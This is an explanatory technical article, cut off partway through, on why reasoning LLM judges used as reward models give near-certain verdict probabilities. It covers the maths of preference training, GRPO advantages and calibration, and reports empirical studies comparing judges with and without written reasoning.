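# Verdict concentration in reasoning judge models used as reward models

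## How a judge model's verdict becomes a training reward

Developers of language models often have one model judge another's answers, then train the second model toward the answers the judge prefers. The judge can express its preference as a probability. If it writes out its reasoning before deciding, that probability often ends up very close to 0 or 1, even when the same judge might prefer the other answer on a second run. Researchers reported this as early as 2022 and have since called it sharpening, committing or polarization. Here we call it *verdict concentration*.

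Suppose a user asks why the sky is blue, in words a ten-year-old can follow. Answer A takes three sentences and leaves out most of the physics. Answer B takes a page, gets the physics right, and uses the word "wavelength" twice. Reasonable readers would split on this pair, with somewhat more of them choosing A. A judge that has to answer at once might put a probability of 0.65 on A. Let the same judge first write two paragraphs, in which it dwells on the child's age and concludes that A suits the reader better, and the probability on A might come out at 0.999. (Both figures are illustrative.)

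Both runs pick A, so the difference between them doesn't matter when only counting wins, but it does matter in training. A probability of 0.65 means odds of about 2 to 1, and 0.999 means odds of 999 to 1. A training algorithm that uses the probability without adjustment will push the model toward short, simplified answers much harder in the second case. If another run of written reasoning happens to focus on accuracy instead, the probability may end at 0.001, and the algorithm will then push just as hard in the opposite direction.

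### Preference training

In reinforcement learning, the *policy* is the model being trained. It assigns a probability to each possible answer to a prompt, and training shifts those probabilities toward answers with a higher *reward*, a number that represents how good an answer is. For math problems and code, a program can often compute the reward by checking the result. But no program can check whether an explanation suits a ten-year-old, so the reward for that kind of answer has to come from somebody's preferences.

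*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026) describes the usual pipeline. A developer first fine-tunes a pretrained model on good answers written by people. Annotators then compare pairs of answers to the same prompt, because people often find it much easier to pick the better of two answers than to write an ideal one. In the survey's running example, from the human feedback dataset PRISM, one model answered "Jacob Zuma" when asked who the president of South Africa is. Another named Cyril Ramaphosa and advised checking a current source, and the annotator preferred that answer. In the last stage, a reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts the policy toward the kind of answer that wins such comparisons. It commonly penalizes moving too far from the starting model, because a policy that drifts far enough can exploit weaknesses in the reward without improving.

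Human comparisons are slow and expensive. A *judge*, a language model that compares or scores answers written by another model, can supply comparisons for much less money. Pan, Liang and Lin (2026), in *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning*, point to two known flaws in such judges: they favour their own writing (*self-preference bias*), and they favour an answer for its place in the prompt (*position bias*). The trainer can easily measure position bias by swapping the two answers and asking again. If the judge gives the short sky answer 0.70 when it comes first and 0.60 when it comes second, the average is 0.65 and position moves the verdict by 0.05 in each direction. The judge prompt printed in *Generative Reward Models* (2024) includes instructions to avoid position biases and to disregard length and the assistants' names. The judge may still show position bias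 despite the instruction, so running both orders is a more reliable check.

The judge in the sky example gave a *pairwise verdict*. A judge can also score a single answer, often against a rubric, which is a list of weighted criteria. *Small Language Models as Judges for Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a judge that returns, for each criterion, either a 0 or 1 or a probability that the answer meets it. The reward is the weighted average of these values. With weights of 3, 2 and 1, judgments of 1, 1 and 0 give a reward of 5/6, or 0.83, while probabilities of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.3 give 0.70. Scoring two answers this way also gives a pairwise preference, but a pairwise preference doesn't show which criteria either answer met. The paper therefore treats single-answer labels as richer for training on rubrics.

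### Reading the verdict probability

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and before each one it assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary. At the point where the verdict belongs, the trainer can read off the probabilities of "A" and "B" instead of letting the judge pick one. Some probability always goes to other tokens, such as "The" or a line break, so the trainer normalizes over the allowed verdicts:

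p = P("A") / (P("A") + P("B"))

If the judge puts a probability of 0.52 on "A", 0.28 on "B" and the remaining 0.20 elsewhere, the *verdict probability* for "A" is 0.52 / (0.52 + 0.28) = 0.65. If the judge may also declare a tie, the probability of a tie becomes a third term in the denominator.

A *direct judge* gives its verdict with no written reasoning before it, so the prompt and the two answers settle the value of p. A *reasoning judge* first writes a *reasoning trace*, z, and the verdict probability then depends on what the trace contains. The prompt in *Generative Reward Models* calls for such a trace when it asks the judge to begin by comparing the answers and to provide "a short explanation". The *per-trace probability* is the verdict probability after one particular trace:

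p_z = P("A" | z) / (P("A" | z) + P("B" | z))

where the prompt and both answers stand before z in the judge's input. Because the judge normally samples its trace at random, a second run produces a different z and perhaps a very different p_z. The average of p_z over all the traces the judge might have written is the *trace-averaged probability*, p̄.

The probability from a single trace, p_z, can be far from the average over traces, p̄. Suppose that 65 of every 100 traces about the sky answers end at 0.999 and the other 35 end at 0.001. Then p̄ is 0.65, which matches the direct judge, although no single trace produced a value near that. Verdict concentration is the tendency of p_z to lie close to 0 or 1, and it is compatible with any value of p̄. Running the judge once per pair takes the least compute, but it gives the trainer only p_z, and the winner usually appears in the trace before the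 verdict token.

Whether a verdict of 0.999 is a problem depends on how often the judge is right when it gives that score. A judge is well *calibrated* if its stated probabilities match how often it is right, so that about 80% of the verdicts it gives at 0.8 are correct. Without a defined meaning like this, a score is hard to interpret. *R3* (2025) gives the example of a reward of 0.6543 on a scale from 0 to 1, which could stand for helpfulness, correctness, coherence or something else.

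Reasoning judges appeal mainly because of their accuracy, which is separate from calibration. *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (2026) compares reasoning judges with direct judges on creative writing, using a stronger "gold" judge to supply the reference labels. Reasoning judges agreed with those labels more often at every model size studied, though the margin varied. For a reasoning judge with four billion parameters, reinforcement learning raised agreement from 60.0% to 83.2%, while imitating a larger model's traces raised it only to 64.7%. If a judge with 83.2% accuracy gave every verdict at 0.999, it would be wrong about 168 times in a thousand, while its stated probability implies one error. The gold judge itself matched readers' votes on 79% of held-out story pairs, so verdicts of 0.999 would be even more overconfident as predictions of what readers prefer.

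### Verdicts as labels for a preference model

Trainers turn verdicts into rewards in two ways. In the older one, the judge replaces human annotators. It compares many pairs of responses, and the trainer records each result as either a *hard label*, which gives only the winner as 1 or 0, or a *soft label*, which gives the probability, such as 0.65.

The trainer then fits a *preference model*, a separate model that reads a prompt with one answer and returns a single score, r. As Liu and colleagues explain, developers often build it from a pretrained language model by replacing the final output layer with one that produces a single number. The Bradley–Terry formula, which dates from 1952, connects scores to preferences:

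P(A beats B) = σ(r_A − r_B), where σ(t) = 1 / (1 + e^(−t))

The sigmoid function σ turns any number into a probability. A score gap of 0 gives 0.5, and a gap of 2 gives 0.88. The probabilities depend only on the gaps, so adding 5 to every score doesn't change them. Fitting the model means finding the scores that make the recorded labels most likely.

Solving the formula for the gap gives

r_A − r_B = log(p / (1 − p))

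and the right-hand side is the *log-odds* of p. At 0.5 the log-odds are 0, at 0.65 they are 0.62, at 0.9 they are 2.2 and at 0.999 they are 6.9. They grow without limit as p approaches 1, so a hard label of 1 corresponds to no finite gap. The two judgments of the sky answers look moderately different as probabilities, 0.65 against 0.999. As score gaps they differ by a factor of eleven, and score gaps are what the policy goes on to learn from. Once the preference model is ready, it scores the policy's answers throughout training and the judge has no further part.

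### The judge inside the training loop

The other route uses the judge's scores directly as the reward, without a preference model. The policy writes answers, and the judge scores them during training. The judge usually gives one score for the whole answer. In Pan and colleagues' formal description of such outcome-level rewards, the last token receives the entire reward and every earlier token receives zero, so the update for what may be hundreds of tokens depends on a single number.

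A common algorithm for this is *GRPO* (group relative policy optimization). The policy writes a group of G answers to the same prompt, the judge gives each a reward r_i, and the algorithm computes an *advantage* for each answer:

advantage_i = (r_i − mean(r_1, …, r_G)) / std(r_1, …, r_G)

where std is the standard deviation within the group. The update makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and answers with a negative one less likely, in proportion to its size.

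If the reward is the verdict probability that an answer beats a fixed reference answer, four answers might receive 0.65, 0.55, 0.45 and 0.35. The mean is 0.50 and the standard deviation is 0.11, so the advantages are +1.34, +0.45, −0.45 and −1.34. If a reasoning judge instead scores the same four at 0.999, 0.999, 0.001 and 0.001, the advantages become +1, +1, −1 and −1, and the reward no longer distinguishes the best answer from the second best. This example assumes that each trace reached the more likely verdict. If p̄ for the second answer is 0.55 and nearly every trace ends close to 0 or 1, a single trace will judge that answer worse than the reference about 45% of the time.

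Some developers don't divide by the standard deviation. The training objective in Moonshot AI's *Kimi K2 Technical Report* (2025) uses only the reward minus the group mean, so the scale of the rewards directly affects the size of the update. In the example, when the verdicts concentrate, the best answer's advantage rises from 0.15 to about 0.5, and the second-best answer's rises tenfold, from 0.05 to about 0.5. Dividing by the standard deviation removes most of this inflation, but it can't restore the lost ordering of the answers.

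### Which laboratories use judges this way

DeepSeek moved toward judge-based rewards in stages. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) describes a model that judged answers to open-ended questions for its own training, using a vote over several judgments. Voting over six judgments raised its average score on RewardBench, a test of judging ability, from 87.0 to 89.6. With *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the company stopped using conventional score-producing reward models in post-training. For tasks that are hard to verify, the policy acts as the judge, working from rubrics, and reinforcement learning improves both its judging and its answering. DeepSeek says this brings the model's reasoning into the evaluation, and credits it with "highly robust scoring".

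Moonshot's Kimi K2 also judges its own answers, ranking them by comparing pairs against several sets of rubrics. The developers keep updating the judge with results from tasks that a program can check. The *Kimi K2.5 Technical Report* (2026) extends model-based judging to coding agents, search agents and other settings, and describes judges that act "not as binary adjudicators, but as fine-grained evaluators". This is a design goal, and verdict concentration would work against it wherever the reward is a verdict probability.

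Two other companies, NVIDIA and the e-commerce company Shopee, specify what their reasoning judges output. For *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025), NVIDIA trained a 235-billion-parameter Qwen3 model to reason through the strengths and weaknesses of two answers. The judge then gives each answer a helpfulness score from 1 to 5 and the pair a ranking score from 1 (the first is far superior) to 6 (the second is far superior). These scales allow the verdict itself to show a slight preference, without anyone reading token probabilities. Shopee's judge, described in *Each Prompt Matters* (2025), ends a structured chain of reasoning with A, B or a tie. When a reference answer is available, the policy gets a reward of 1 for matching or beating it and 0 for falling short. This reward would be 0 or 1 however unsure the judge was, so verdict concentration removes no further information from it.

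## How concentrated verdicts are, with and without written reasoning

Measuring verdict concentration requires the probabilities behind the verdicts, ideally both with and without written reasoning for each pair of answers. Few people have published that comparison. In the most complete one, from 2025, written reasoning reduced the spread of the verdicts in all twelve reported cases, moderately in ten and by a very large amount in two.

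### Measures of concentration

The most common measure here is the standard deviation of the verdict distribution. Count a win for A as 1 and a win for B as 0. If the judge puts probability p on A, the standard deviation is √(p(1 − p)), which peaks at 0.5 for an even split and shrinks to zero as p approaches either end. For a judge that gives scores from 1 to 9, the researcher first rescales the scores to run from 0 to 1. (This is the spread within a single verdict, unlike the standard deviation in GRPO.)

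Entropy measures the same thing in bits:

H = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

An even split has an entropy of 1 bit and a certain verdict has 0. *Certain but not Probable?* (2025) notes that researchers often have probabilities for only some of the possible tokens and have to group the rest into a single "other" outcome. This discards any uncertainty among the grouped tokens, so the computed entropy is usually slightly too low.

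A third option is to measure the share of verdicts in which the winner's probability exceeds 0.99. This is easy to read, but it treats 0.991 and 0.9999999 the same, although their log-odds are 4.7 and 16.1.

| Probability of the winner | Standard deviation | Entropy (bits) | Counts as above 0.99? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.500 | 1.000 | no |
| 0.65 | 0.477 | 0.934 | no |
| 0.90 | 0.300 | 0.469 | no |
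| 0.99 | 0.099 | 0.081 | no (borderline) |
| 0.999 | 0.032 | 0.011 | yes |

None of the three measures shows whether the judge is right.

### The 2025 comparison

Anthropic's researchers remarked on near-certain verdicts in their 2022 work on Constitutional AI, a method of training models on AI feedback. Wang, Zhang and Choi (2025) measured the effect systematically in *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution*. They tested GPT-4o, Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral-7B and Prometheus-2-7B, an open model specialized in evaluation, as judges. The judges compared 2,985 pairs of answers from RewardBench, each with a known preferred answer, and 1,814 pairs from MT-Bench that people had voted on.

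Each judge evaluated the two answers in three formats: scoring them separately from 1 to 9, scoring both in one prompt, or naming the better one (ranking). For the two formats that show both answers together, the researchers tested both orders. They ran every format with and without an instruction to write a brief explanation first.

When the judge wrote an explanation, the researchers used greedy decoding, which takes the most probable token at every step and so produces one trace per prompt. They then read the probabilities of the possible verdicts at the end of that trace. This measures p_z for a single trace, so their figures contain no estimate of p̄.

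They published standard deviations for two of the four judges:

| Judge and format | RewardBench, with reasoning | RewardBench, without | MT-Bench, with reasoning | MT-Bench, without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, separate scores | 0.039 | 0.103 | 0.041 | 0.116 |
| GPT-4o, joint scores | 0.042 | 0.066 | 0.038 | 0.064 |
| GPT-4o, ranking | 0.002 | 0.065 | 0.012 | 0.114 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, separate scores | 0.060 | 0.101 | 0.068 | 0.093 |
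| Llama-3.1-8B, joint scores | 0.054 | 0.106 | 0.047 | 0.092 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, ranking | 0.215 | 0.318 | 0.186 | 0.331 |

The spread is smaller with reasoning in every row, but the size of the drop varies widely. For GPT-4o's ranking verdicts, the spread shrinks about 32-fold on RewardBench and about 10-fold on MT-Bench. In the other ten comparisons, it shrinks by a factor of 1.4 to 2.8. Treating the 0.002 as typical would therefore greatly overstate how much a short explanation narrows a judge's verdicts.

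If every ranking verdict on RewardBench carried the same confidence, Llama's standard deviations would correspond to a winner's probability of about 0.89 without reasoning and 0.95 with it, and GPT-4o's to about 0.996 and 0.999996. On that assumption, GPT-4o was already close to certain without reasoning, and reasoning raised its log-odds from about 5.5 to about 12.4. Llama's standard deviation with reasoning was still more than three times GPT-4o's without it. At least in the ranking format, the choice of model affected concentration more than reasoning did.

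These conversions are rough because different mixtures of verdicts can give the same average. GPT-4o's 0.065 could also come from 13% of verdicts being evenly split and the rest being completely certain. With an average of 0.002, at most about 0.4% of verdicts could be evenly split.

GPT-4o's figures rely on only the 20 most probable tokens at each position, because OpenAI's interface returned no others. In a separate test with scores from 1 to 99, Wang and colleagues found that those tokens held about 90% of the probability when GPT-4o gave its score directly, and more than 99% when it reasoned first. The limit therefore probably hid some of the spread in the direct scores on that scale. It should matter much less when the judge chooses among nine scores or between two verdicts.

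### What happened to accuracy

A researcher can turn a distribution over scores into a decision in at least two ways, by comparing each answer's most probable score (the mode) or its probability-weighted average (the mean). Suppose a judge gives answer A a 7 with probability 0.6 and an 8 with probability 0.4, and gives answer B a 7 with probability 0.6 and a 6 with probability 0.4. The two answers tie at 7 on the mode, but A wins on the mean, 7.4 to 6.6.

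The mean was more accurate than the mode in 92 of the 120 cases that Wang and colleagues compared, and ties explain much of the gap. When Llama scored answers directly, the mode produced a tie on 35% of RewardBench pairs, and the mean picked the right answer on 69% of those. After reasoning, ties fell to 27% of pairs, but the mean was right on only 60% of them. GPT-4o followed the same pattern, with the mean's accuracy on ties falling from 72% to 64%. This suggests that the spread that reasoning removed contained usable information about slight preferences, although the two sets of tied pairs aren't identical.

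In the two scoring formats, judges that used the mean did better without reasoning in 30 of 40 cases. For separate scores on RewardBench, removing the reasoning raised accuracy by 6.5 points on average with the mean and by 1.4 points with the mode. Most of that gain came from the small models. Prometheus went from 64.6% to 75.2%, while GPT-4o went from 87.4% to 88.0%.

When the judges ranked two answers in one step, reasoning helped the three small judges instead of hurting them. With the mean, it raised Llama's accuracy from 68.6% to 74.2% on RewardBench and from 76.5% to 80.0% on MT-Bench. Prometheus scored 33.4% on MT-Bench without an explanation and 75.4% with one. Wang and colleagues suggest that comparing two answers in one step requires a stronger judge, so a small model gains more from reasoning through the comparison than it loses from the reduced spread in its verdicts. For GPT-4o,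 reasoning lowered accuracy from 90.5% to 88.6% on RewardBench but raised it from 85.9% to 87.3% on MT-Bench.

With reasoning, GPT-4o's probabilities got worse even though its accuracy got better. The researchers also measured squared error, the average squared difference between the judge's probability and the human label. On MT-Bench the label was the average of the human votes, and this time they included pairs on which people disagreed. GPT-4o's squared error was 0.136 with reasoning and 0.101 without. If 65% of voters prefer A, a verdict of 0.999 for A matches the majority but has a squared error of (0.999 − 0.65)², or 0.12, while a verdict of 0.65 has none. Llama, whose verdicts stayed far more spread out, improved on both measures when it reasoned, with its squared error falling from 0.135 to 0.126.

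The spread of a judge's verdicts tracks human disagreement only loosely. On 961 MT-Bench pairs with several human votes each, the rank correlation between the spread of the votes and the spread of GPT-4o's ranking verdicts was 0.27 without reasoning and 0.19 with it. Llama's ranking verdicts showed no significant correlation with or without reasoning. Trainers who remove the reasoning to recover spread therefore can't rely on that spread to identify the pairs people disagree on.

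### Near-certain verdicts can still change

The 2025 data show how far a near-certain verdict can move, in the runs where the researchers swapped the order of the two answers.

When GPT-4o ranked RewardBench pairs with reasoning, swapping the order of the answers changed its probability for a given answer by 0.086 on average. The average *squared* change was 0.083. Squaring a number between 0 and 1 makes it smaller unless it is 0 or 1, so two averages this close mean that nearly all the change came from complete reversals. On about 8% of the pairs, GPT-4o was almost certain of one answer in one order and of the other answer in the other order. Without reasoning, the average change was practically the same, 0.087, but the average squared change was only 0.037. So with reasoning, swapping the answers caused fewer but much larger changes.

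Swapping the answers changes the prompt, so it isn't quite the same as running a judge twice on the same input. *OSReward* (Sun, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) tested repeat runs directly. Its benchmark contains 1,019 human-labeled records of AI agents operating computers and phones, and each judge decides whether the agent completed its task. Re-running the same judge on the same record at a temperature of 0.7 (temperature controls the randomness in choosing each token) flipped between 6% and 9% of the verdicts.

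Before each verdict, these judges wrote a brief "Thought" explaining why the task succeeded or failed. But the paper reports only verdicts, not their probabilities, so we can't tell how certain the judge was when it flipped. Overall accuracy stayed stable from run to run because errors in one direction roughly offset errors in the other. Sun and colleagues point out that this stability is limited reassurance for training, where each record's label has its own effect. Among the judges they re-ran, the flip rate varied by a factor of about 1.5, and GPT-5.5 had the lowest.

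Setting the temperature to zero, which makes the judge always take its most probable token, reduces the flipping but doesn't end it. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) reports that this cut GPT-4o-mini's flip rate from 13.3% to 2.8% and GPT-4.1-mini's from 13.9% to 7.9%. In this small sample, GPT-4.1-mini's verdict still varied on 7 of 29 questions, and on one of them it flipped half the time. Earlier repeat-run studies, as summarized in *Reliability without Validity* (2026), found the same verdict more than 95% of the time at temperature 0 and as little as 70% of the time at temperature 1.

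The flips also cluster on particular items. Ayyagari (2026), in *Pinned and Still Unstable*, ran four judges ten times each at temperature 0. On Arena-Hard, a set of 500 difficult user prompts, Gemini 2.5 Pro had an overall flip rate of 4.9%. On the items where its verdict ever changed, the rate was about 40%, which implies that its verdict changed on roughly one item in eight. A single run was therefore enough for most comparisons, but not much better than a coin toss for a minority. The judges differed far more than in *OSReward*. Claude Haiku 4.5 flipped on 0.13% of Arena-Hard verdicts, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 on 5% to 10%. Ayyagari suspects that the flips come from tiny differences in how cloud hardware orders its arithmetic and groups requests, but didn't isolate the cause.

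Some evidence suggests that reasoning makes judges more stable, and none of the findings above show the opposite. In *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025), telling judges to skip the explanation made their judgments less consistent overall. Qwen3-30B, one of the weaker judges, degraded by 52% on the hard items, while the strongest judges, such as DeepSeek-V3, held steady on those items or became more robust. Reasoning can therefore lead a judge to the same answer more often while also raising the stated probability of each answer, and the stated probability may well rise by more than the consistency does.

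### Newer reasoning models

The judges in the 2025 comparison wrote a short explanation because the prompt told them to, whereas current reasoning models are trained to deliberate at length. There are few measurements of these models' verdict probabilities, and the closest substantial evidence comes from question answering, not judging.

Müller, Popovič and colleagues (2026), in *Semantic Calibration Prevails Where Token Confidence Fails*, gave models from several developers multiple-choice questions, ranging from factual recall to graduate-level science, and recorded the probability of each answer letter. They compared base models, which have had only general pretraining, with instruction-tuned models and reasoning models. For reasoning models, they read the probabilities after the reasoning trace, as a trainer would for a reasoning judge.

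Many of the instruction-tuned models put nearly all the probability on one letter for almost every question, a pattern the researchers call polarization. Mistral's instruction-tuned models were an exception. Polarization fits GPT-4o's near-certainty as a direct judge. A judge built on an instruction-tuned model may have little spread left in its verdict probabilities before it writes any reasoning.

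The reasoning models split into two groups. OpenAI's gpt-oss models and Mistral's Magistral settled on one option early in the trace, and their probabilities collapsed onto it. Qwen3 and the distilled DeepSeek-R1 models (smaller Llama and Qwen models trained to imitate the original R1) weighed several options and kept their probabilities more spread out, but their traces were much longer. These models were calibrated about as well as the corresponding base models, or better. Müller and colleagues think differences in training are the most likely explanation for the split, but the developers haven't disclosed enough about their training for anyone to test this.

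If the split carries over to judging, verdict concentration depends on the kind of reasoning a model has learned, and some reasoning judges will show it much less than others. But it may not carry over. A science question has one correct option, so a model that has worked out the answer has good reason to be certain. When a judge compares two explanations of why the sky is blue, readers may disagree about which is better, however long the judge thinks.

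Müller and colleagues also separate polarization from overconfidence, and the distinction applies directly to judges. A model is overconfident when its probabilities exceed its accuracy, and polarized when it gives nearly the same extreme probability to everything. If a judge gives every verdict a probability of 0.99 and is right 99% of the time, it is polarized but not overconfident. A judge whose probabilities range from 0.7 to 0.95 but who is right only 60% of the time is overconfident but not polarized.

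Expected calibration error, a standard measure of calibration, can miss polarization. It groups verdicts by their stated probability, measures the gap between probability and accuracy in each group, and averages the gaps. If a judge gives every verdict at 0.9 and is right 90% of the time, the error is zero, even though its probabilities don't distinguish easy pairs from hard ones. Müller and colleagues therefore plot the full distribution of probabilities alongside the error.

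The more recent *Cherry-pick Override* (2026) also found extreme concentration when a judge gave its verdict without reasoning first. Instructed to answer with a single letter, the judge gave the three verdicts it rejected log probabilities between −24 and −30, or less than one chance in ten billion each. Punctuation marks and fragments of text were more probable than any of the three.

Changing the prompts would not be enough to repeat the 2025 comparison on newer models. *SLMJury* (2026) notes that models which always reason need random sampling and can't produce valid output under greedy decoding. When the experimenters limited such models to ten tokens for a verdict, the models used all ten on reasoning and never reached a verdict. A researcher therefore can't use a single greedy trace from these models as the reference, or compare them with a version of the same judge that gives verdicts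 without reasoning.

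## Why the verdict is nearly certain once the reasoning is written

A reasoning judge has usually stated the winner in its trace before it reaches the verdict token. The verdict probability then measures how likely the model is to repeat that conclusion, which is much easier to predict than which answer readers would prefer. Most of the uncertainty about the winner was resolved earlier, while the model was generating the trace. The usual way of training reasoning judges probably makes the verdict even more certain.

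### How the trace settles the verdict

When the judge begins its trace comparing the two explanations of why the sky is blue, several openings are plausible, such as the child's age or the accuracy of the physics, and it samples one. Every later token depends on that opening. If the judge starts with the child's age, the next sentences will probably discuss sentence length and hard words, which favour answer A. Soon the trace contains the sentence "A suits the reader better", and only the verdict is left to write. Writers almost never follow such a sentence with a verdict for B, so a model that has learned from their text puts nearly all its probability on "A". If the judge had started with accuracy, the same process could have led it to B with the same certainty.

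Hong, Yu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Training LLM Judges from Language Feedback via Position-Selective Self-Distillation* that on subjective comparisons the verdict depends heavily on which criteria the judge invokes and how it weighs them. In one of their examples, the human annotator had stressed factual details, but a Qwen3 judge comparing stories gave "Originality" a probability of 0.83 when naming a criterion. About one run in six would have named something else at that point.

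Garcia (2026), in *The Last Word Often Wins*, tested whether models copy a stated conclusion, using grade-school math problems instead of judging. The models read a finished chain of reasoning that ended in an explicit answer line, then gave their own answer. Garcia varied whether the reasoning was correct and whether the answer line was correct:

| Reasoning | Answer line | Qwen2.5-3B answers correctly | Qwen3-8B answers correctly |
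|---|---|---|---|
| correct | correct | 100% | 100% |
| wrong | correct | 95% | 99% |
| correct | wrong | 40% | 35% |
| wrong | wrong | 2% | 5% |

The answer line mattered far more than the reasoning above it, but larger models copied it less often. When correct reasoning ended in a wrong answer line, Qwen2.5-7B followed it every time, the 14-billion-parameter Phi-4 did so 30% of the time, and Qwen2.5-32B did so 1% of the time.

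A large judge may therefore do more than repeat the conclusion in its last sentence. In a math problem, though, the intermediate steps still contain the correct result, and a capable model can recover it. A comparison of two explanations contains no such calculation, and its earlier sentences usually support its conclusion, so a large judge that weighed the whole trace again could still end up nearly certain. Researchers could test this by deleting or reversing the concluding sentence of a judge's trace and measuring the verdict probability again. Garcia recorded answers but not their probabilities, so the experiment shows what the final answer depends on, but not how concentrated the probabilities are.

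### Two attempts to find doubt in the verdict token

*Cherry-pick Override* examines the verdict token of actual judges, which check a claim against evidence and return one of four verdicts: the evidence supports the claim, refutes it, is conflicting, or is insufficient. The judges often chose "supports" or "refutes" when the dataset's label was "conflicting". If they had almost chosen "conflicting", its probability at the verdict token should have been close to that of the verdict they chose.

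The first attempt was the single-letter test from the previous section. Punctuation marks and text fragments were more probable than any rejected verdict, and the chosen letter wasn't always the first token. The paper treats this as a failed measurement because the test compared the verdicts with other ways of continuing the text more than with each other.

The second attempt returned to the normal prompt, in which the judge fills in a structured record with named fields. The probe measured probabilities at the token that begins the verdict, where the alternatives are the other verdict words. Over 279 verdicts from OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, the median probability of the chosen verdict was 1.000 and the minimum was 0.99998. In 57 cases the judge picked a direction although the label was "conflicting", and "conflicting" was not among the twenty most probable tokens in any of them. Across all 279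 verdicts, "conflicting" was the second most probable token only once.

The paper attributes the near-certain verdict to the order of the record's fields, with reasoning before the verdict. The written reasoning has already committed the judge to a verdict, and the verdict token "transcribes that commitment rather than deciding it". On this account, a label's absence at the verdict token is not evidence that the judge never considered it.

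Other results in the paper support that reading. In a fresh conversation, GPT-5.6 Terra identified the evidence as mixed on 29 of the 44 conflicting claims where it had chosen a direction, and Claude Sonnet 5 did so on 28 of 45. In another condition, the judges listed the evidence on each side before giving a verdict. GPT-5.6 Terra still chose a direction on 27 conflicting claims, and for 18 of them its list included evidence against that choice. The paper reports token probabilities only for other models, so nobody has yet shown written counterevidence and a near-certain verdict token in the same trace.

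The probe also can't show that reasoning caused the concentration, because the single-letter verdicts, which came after little or no reasoning, were extremely concentrated too. Copying explains why the verdict token shows no visible uncertainty after a written conclusion, but a verdict can be nearly certain for other reasons. The paired measurements by Wang and colleagues, with and without an explanation, are better evidence of the effect of reasoning.

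### Where the doubt goes

A short calculation shows what happens to the judge's doubt. Let V be 1 if the judge chooses A and 0 if it chooses B. After a particular trace z, the judge chooses A with probability p_z, so the variance of V is p_z(1 − p_z). Over all the traces it might write, it chooses A with probability p̄, so the overall variance is p̄(1 − p̄). Writing E for the average over traces,

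E[p_z(1 − p_z)] = p̄ − E[p_z²]

Var(p_z) = E[p_z²] − p̄²

Adding the two lines cancels E[p_z²] and leaves

p̄(1 − p̄) = E[p_z(1 − p_z)] + Var(p_z)

The left side is the judge's total uncertainty about the pair. On the right, E[p_z(1 − p_z)] is the average uncertainty that remains after a trace, and Var(p_z) is the variation between traces. When verdicts concentrate, p_z(1 − p_z) is close to zero for almost every trace, so any substantial uncertainty must come mostly from variation between traces.

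Here are three judges with the same p̄ of 0.6, and so the same total variance of 0.24:

| Where the traces end | Doubt within traces | Disagreement between traces |
|---|---|---|
| all at 0.6 | 0.240 | 0 |
| half at 0.8, half at 0.4 | 0.200 | 0.040 |
| about 60% at 0.999, the rest at 0.001 | 0.001 | 0.239 |

In the last row, more than 99% of the judge's uncertainty comes from differences between reasoning traces. A trainer who runs that judge once sees a probability for A of either 0.999 or 0.001. A judge that would choose A on practically every run could also give 0.999, so a single run can't distinguish the two judges when it returns that value.

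Counting how often the verdict changes between runs doesn't distinguish the three judges either. If the judge samples its verdict as well as its trace, two independent runs disagree with probability 2p̄(1 − p̄), which is 0.48 in every row. To measure how much of the uncertainty comes from differences between traces and how much remains once a trace is written, a researcher needs verdict probabilities from several traces on the same pair.

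*Probability is Not Enough* (2026) makes a similar distinction for models that answer questions. It separates the uncertainty before the model follows a particular reasoning path, which researchers often estimate by sampling several answers, from the uncertainty that remains given one path. The second is about whether the final answer is reliable, which p_z doesn't measure. After a poor trace, a judge can be nearly certain to write a particular verdict even though that verdict is quite likely to be wrong.

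We can also track the judge's uncertainty through the trace. *Conserved Verdicts, Drifting Commitments* (2026) defines the expected final outcome of a reasoning chain given everything the model has written so far. For a judge, this would be the probability that it will choose A. This probability equals p̄ before the first token and p_z just before the verdict. Its average change at each step is zero, because the current value already accounts for any predictable change.

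In the sky example, suppose two-thirds of traces open with the child's age, and the judge then chooses A with probability 0.85. The rest open with accuracy, and the judge then chooses A with probability 0.25. The average is still 0.65, but the opening alone produces a variance of 0.08 between traces, about a third of the total of 0.23. By the time the judge writes its conclusion, its later choices have turned nearly all the remaining variance into differences between traces.

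### Training that rewards only the right verdict

Copying doesn't require special training as a judge. In the 2025 comparison, GPT-4o's verdicts became more concentrated when the prompt merely asked for a short explanation. But the training for dedicated reasoning judges commonly gives no credit for expressing doubt. In the dominant method, as Hong and colleagues describe it, the judge writes a trace and a verdict, and receives a reward of 1 if the verdict matches the human label and 0 if it doesn't.

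Suppose that on pairs of a certain kind, the label favours A with probability a. A judge that chooses A with probability p̄ then has an expected reward of

a·p̄ + (1 − a)(1 − p̄) = (1 − a) + (2a − 1)·p̄

The expected reward is linear in p̄, so whenever a is above one half, the best value is p̄ = 1. If a is 0.6, a judge that matches the split in the labels earns 0.52 on average, while a judge that always chooses A earns 0.60. A later section covers rewards that do give credit for a probability of 0.6 when it matches the labels.

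The formula contains p̄ but not p_z, so the three judges in the last table would all receive the same reward. When this reward is maximized, every trace reaches the same verdict, which removes both the uncertainty within traces and the disagreement between them. Hong and colleagues note that this kind of reinforcement learning tends to lower a model's entropy during training, so the judge explores a narrower range of criteria. A judge trained this way could become more consistent without becoming more accurate.

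Kwiatkowski, Butt and colleagues (2026), in *Likelihood-Based Reward Designs for General LLM Reasoning*, compared 0/1 rewards with rewards equal to the log probability of the correct answer. Their models answered questions and did not act as judges. These are some of their results for two three-billion-parameter models on DeepScaleR, a set of math problems:

| Model and reward | Accuracy, greedy | Accuracy, sampled | Log probability of correct answer, one trace | Same, averaging over 32 traces |
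|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, 0/1 | 38.3% | 38.6% | −3.55 | −2.38 |
| Qwen, log probability | 37.9% | 25.8% | −0.59 | −0.56 |
| Llama, 0/1 | 28.6% | 28.5% | −2.77 | −2.01 |
| Llama, log probability | 32.4% | 18.0% | −0.83 | −0.79 |

(The log probabilities are averages per token of the answer.)

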